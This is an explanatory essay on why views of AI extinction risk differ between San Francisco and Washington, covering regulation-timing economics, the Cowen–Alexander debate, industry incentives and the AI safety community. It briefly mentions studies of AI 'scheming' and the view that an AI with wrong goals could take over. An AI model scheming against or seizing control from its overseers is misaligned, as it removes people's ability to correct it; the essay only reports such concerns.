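An example shows how two reasonable people can disagree about acting early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous. Safety rules cost $10 billion, and nobody gets the money back if the rules turn out to be unnecessary. Without rules, a dangerous AI will sooner or later cause an irreversible disaster costing $1,000 billion. The government can impose the rules now or wait two years, by which time everyone will know whether the AI is dangerous. Suppose also that the rules always work and that a dollar in two years is worth the same as a dollar today.

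Never regulating would cost $100 billion on average, so the rules are a bargain compared with having none. Waiting may still be cheaper. If a dangerous AI has a 5% chance of causing the disaster during the two years, the calculation is:

- Expected loss while waiting: 10% × 5% × $1,000 billion = $5 billion
- Expected cost of imposing rules later: 10% × 95% × $10 billion = $0.95 billion

Waiting costs a total of $5.95 billion, compared with $10 billion for regulating now. If the chance of an early disaster is 20% instead, waiting costs $20.8 billion and the government should act immediately. The two options cost the same when the chance is about 9%.

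Rules can also delay useful things, such as new medicines. If regulating costs another $15 billion because of these delays, waiting is slightly better again, even with a 20% chance of early disaster. If the disaster is ten times as costly, regulating early is once more the better choice.

| Assumptions | Average cost of regulating now | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of early disaster | $10 billion | $5.95 billion |
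| 20% chance of early disaster | $10 billion | $20.8 billion |
| 20% chance, and rules delay $15 billion of benefits | $25 billion | $22 billion |
| The same, with a disaster ten times as costly | $25 billion | $202 billion |

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a society that expects to learn more should give extra weight to choices it can reverse, even if it doesn't dislike risk. That favors acting before an irreversible disaster. In a 1994 book on investment, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck stressed that spending money one cannot recover also closes off an option, which favors waiting. Rinehart uses their work to argue that precaution has an overlooked drawback, because society loses the benefits of innovation in the meantime.

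He is right about the cost, but the theory does not imply that waiting is generally better. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) considered a pollution policy that costs $2 billion and prevents an expected $2.5 billion of damage. Waiting ten years is still better by $87 million, because the damage may turn out to be smaller than expected. If the pollutant disappears half as quickly, so that the damage is harder to undo, acting immediately is better by $162 million.

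Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty about the cost of damage strengthens the case for waiting, even if the average cost stays the same. This seems to favor those who want to see what AI does before regulating it. But his model assumes that society always survives to make the second decision, and people who fear extinction think it might not.

Waiting also helps only if people learn something. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while learning about its dangers. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, pointed out that people discover some harms only by using a technology, which favors faster adoption, especially if it can be reversed. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in the journal *Economic Policy*,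 gives the replacement of workers as an example. Nobody could correct an irreversible loss of control after discovering it that way. Someone worried about jobs can therefore use this reasoning to argue for faster adoption, while someone worried about extinction can use it to argue for delay.

Estimates of what safety is worth depend heavily on their inputs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting for society would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a tiny long-run risk of extinction, particularly if the planner values the future highly and expects AI to bring fast growth. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that must limit its monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any advance by more than a year. The laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development while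 continuing some safety research. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

The 75% figure is the judgment of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The result also requires safety research to be productive enough, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides.

Tyler Cowen, whose agnosticism Rinehart shared, objects to such probabilities altogether. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, so nobody can foresee AI's. He considers every specific long-term scenario unlikely, including extinction. He thinks people who argue about the subject for long become gloomier because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain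 how everything might hold together.

He also argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so the country may as well get AI's benefits, and get them before China does.

The Bay Area psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing what will happen does not make it safe. If a hundred-mile-long alien spaceship approached Earth, being able to list a hundred things the aliens might want would not make the chance of their killing everyone 1%. The historical evidence is inconclusive, since no major invention has wiped out humanity but more intelligent human species replaced their predecessors. Alexander put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%.

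Alexander has the better argument about uncertainty. A government that waits is acting as if the chance of early disaster were low enough to justify waiting, even if no one has estimated it. Cowen's confidence in AI's "immense benefits" is also a forecast. But Alexander's 33% estimate is a personal judgment, and he hardly answers the argument that standing still is impossible. Someone who accepts that argument could still support safety work, as Cowen does, having funded some of it.

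### Money and votes

The AI industry gives its employees financial reasons to keep quiet about danger. 2800miles' *AI Is a New Input in Young People’s Career Calculus* explains that start-ups commonly give early employees stock options, which may be worth millions if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. About 4,000 current and former SpaceX employees became millionaires when the company went public in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had also filed to go public. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, saw people scramble for lucrative AI jobs even when they had ethical concerns about the work.

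In the writer's experience, young people in San Francisco mainly fear missing out on this wealth or losing their place in society. Young people in Washington are calmer about their own careers. They often take low-paying jobs for the mission or the prestige, and talk more about AI's limitations than its possibilities. One congressional staff member was not worried about being replaced because they were "not building a product, but serving a community." The writer relies largely on conversations with peers, but the account shows that even job loss can be a personal fear in San Francisco and a policy issue in Washington.

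Many employees of AI companies warn about extinction, which suggests that owning shares does not keep them quiet. Many signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said senior colleagues were generally more worried, and senior people usually own more shares. Companies do apply some pressure, however. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI researcher said there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for discussing its downsides. Another former employee described policy, legal and communications staff searching drafts for anything unflattering.

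Critics conclude the opposite and repeat the charge that warnings are marketing. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) argued that promises of paradise and threats of apocalypse both help sell AI. De et al. (2026) similarly see talk of safety as a strategy that organizations with enough resources use to influence the public and regulators. But if warnings were only advertising, it is hard to see why OpenAI's communications staff would make them harder to publish.

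Some people have also made sacrifices for what they said or did. Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google, Coxon gave up his shares, and Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is more ambiguous, because the company gave up sales but got enormous publicity. These cases are good evidence that some of the speakers were sincere, but they are not evidence that AI will kill everyone, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

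Lindsay also suspects Washington, where defense contractors and the offices that buy weapons gain from talk of China or Russia winning in AI. One could equally suspect Jensen Huang, who sells chips and has played down the danger. Almost everyone in the debate has some stake in the answer, so finding a motive does little to show who is right.

Members of Congress have to win elections, so they are likely to concentrate on harms that voters complain about. The evidence supports this prediction. Voters brought up electricity bills, jobs and children, and companies hired lobbyists to argue against restrictions, so a member could hear from both groups all week without hearing about superintelligence. The White House framework of March 2026 had the same priorities as the voters. Elections and rivalry between committees also helped delay AI bills that September.

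Electoral incentives do not explain every politician's view of AI risk. Foster and Beyer took the worst risks seriously before many voters asked them to, and it is hard to see what they gained by it.

### Friends, funders and forums

People also learn what to fear from those around them. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how this happens among people concerned with AI safety in their 2024 study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They described an "epistemic community," a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They looked at four activities that sustain it:

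- web forums and career advice
- forecasting
- safety research
- prize competitions

The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The same community has influenced the student's beliefs, friendships and career. People with this background take the community's ideas with them to jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations.

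Transformer reports that some researchers live with, date and socialize online with one another almost exclusively, mostly in London and the Bay Area. The main funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one of their standard answers was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

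This arrangement is fast, which matters to people who expect superintelligence within a few years, but it can let errors through. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of AI "scheming" with ape-language research from fifty years ago. They worry that scientists who expect rogue behavior will be too quick to see it.

If the fear comes mainly from the community, people outside it with similar knowledge should be much less afraid. Field's survey fits that prediction, but the much larger AI Impacts survey found serious concern far beyond safety specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's results also did not depend much on the panel members with ties to effective altruism.

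The fear is also older than the Bay Area community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT on the East Coast, who warned that the catastrophe of machine dominance would come nearer as machines became more efficient.

Safety specialists also disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 of them. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is an AI that takes over because it has the wrong goals, but there was more opposition to standard views than the interviewer expected. This weakens the charge of groupthink, although people who disagree about details can still share a mistaken assumption.

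Ahmed later went further in a podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, whose summary describes a community that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency and is strongly influenced by American hostility toward China. The urgency fits people who think they have only two years left, but hostility toward China is at least as common among national security officials outside that community.

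It is hard to tell whether a forum persuades its readers that AI is dangerous or attracts people who already think so. Even if the forum did persuade them, they could still be right. When a belief has spread among friends, that is a reason to check it carefully, and outside reviewers could do more of the checking.

Washington has its own social pressures. According to 2800miles, young people there get their credibility from the institutions that employ them. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be suspicious of the AI safety community, as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion." A junior aide whose reputation depends on a senator's would have good reason to avoid sounding like a member of that community.

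### Two memories of the internet

People often judge a new technology by the last one. The internet brought many engineers a career, friends and a lot of money, and Jasmine Sun thought this made it hard for them to imagine a worse experience. Many lawmakers remember the Facebook hearings and years of failed attempts to protect children online. They often say they want to act early on AI because they were too late last time.

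If this explanation is right, Washington should act most readily when AI looks like social media, and it has. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, and the GUARD Act on children's chatbots cleared its Senate committee unanimously. Until 2026, proposals about runaway AI attracted much less support.

The explanation works less well in San Francisco. The builders Harbath met may have been cheerful because the internet had helped them, but it had equally helped many of the people who now feared extinction, including Yudkowsky, who built his following on a blog.

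People in Washington drew different lessons from social media. Richard Blumenthal wished Congress had regulated the companies sooner, while David Sacks and many other conservatives worried mainly about censorship. Their politics probably influenced the lessons they drew. A survey could test the effect of that experience by comparing members of Congress who served during the 2018 hearings with those elected later, but none seems to have done so.

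### Party, profession or place

The clearest geographical divide in how people see AI is between cities and the countryside, and San Francisco and Washington are both on the urban side. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) attributes part of the gap in AI use to trust.

Judging by the surveys of state legislators and local officials, Democrats and Republicans differ little on whether AI is risky and much more on what government should do. Even the disagreement about government's role had shrunk by September 2026, when members of both parties in Congress asked for safeguards.

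Profession seems to matter more for beliefs about catastrophe, but broad job titles don't show the difference. The engineers in Field's study agreed more with academics than with safety researchers, some of whom do similar technical work. Specializing in AI safety therefore predicts someone's views better than working in technology does.

Ideology matters most when people agree about the technology, as Stone's Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators did. Cowen and Alexander also both expected AI to transform the world, but Cowen trusted a decentralized society to cope, while Alexander thought that for once the country needed its obstructionists and overactive regulators.

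Another, rougher test is whether people change their minds when they move between the two places, as they should if location shaped their views. Sacks was a San Francisco investor who opposed most regulation, and he kept that view in the White House. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy for Biden and then for Anthropic, and he wanted to keep advanced chips from China in both jobs. Lieu went from alarm to doubt and back without changing jobs. But these are only a few prominent people, and they chose where to work partly because of what they already believed.
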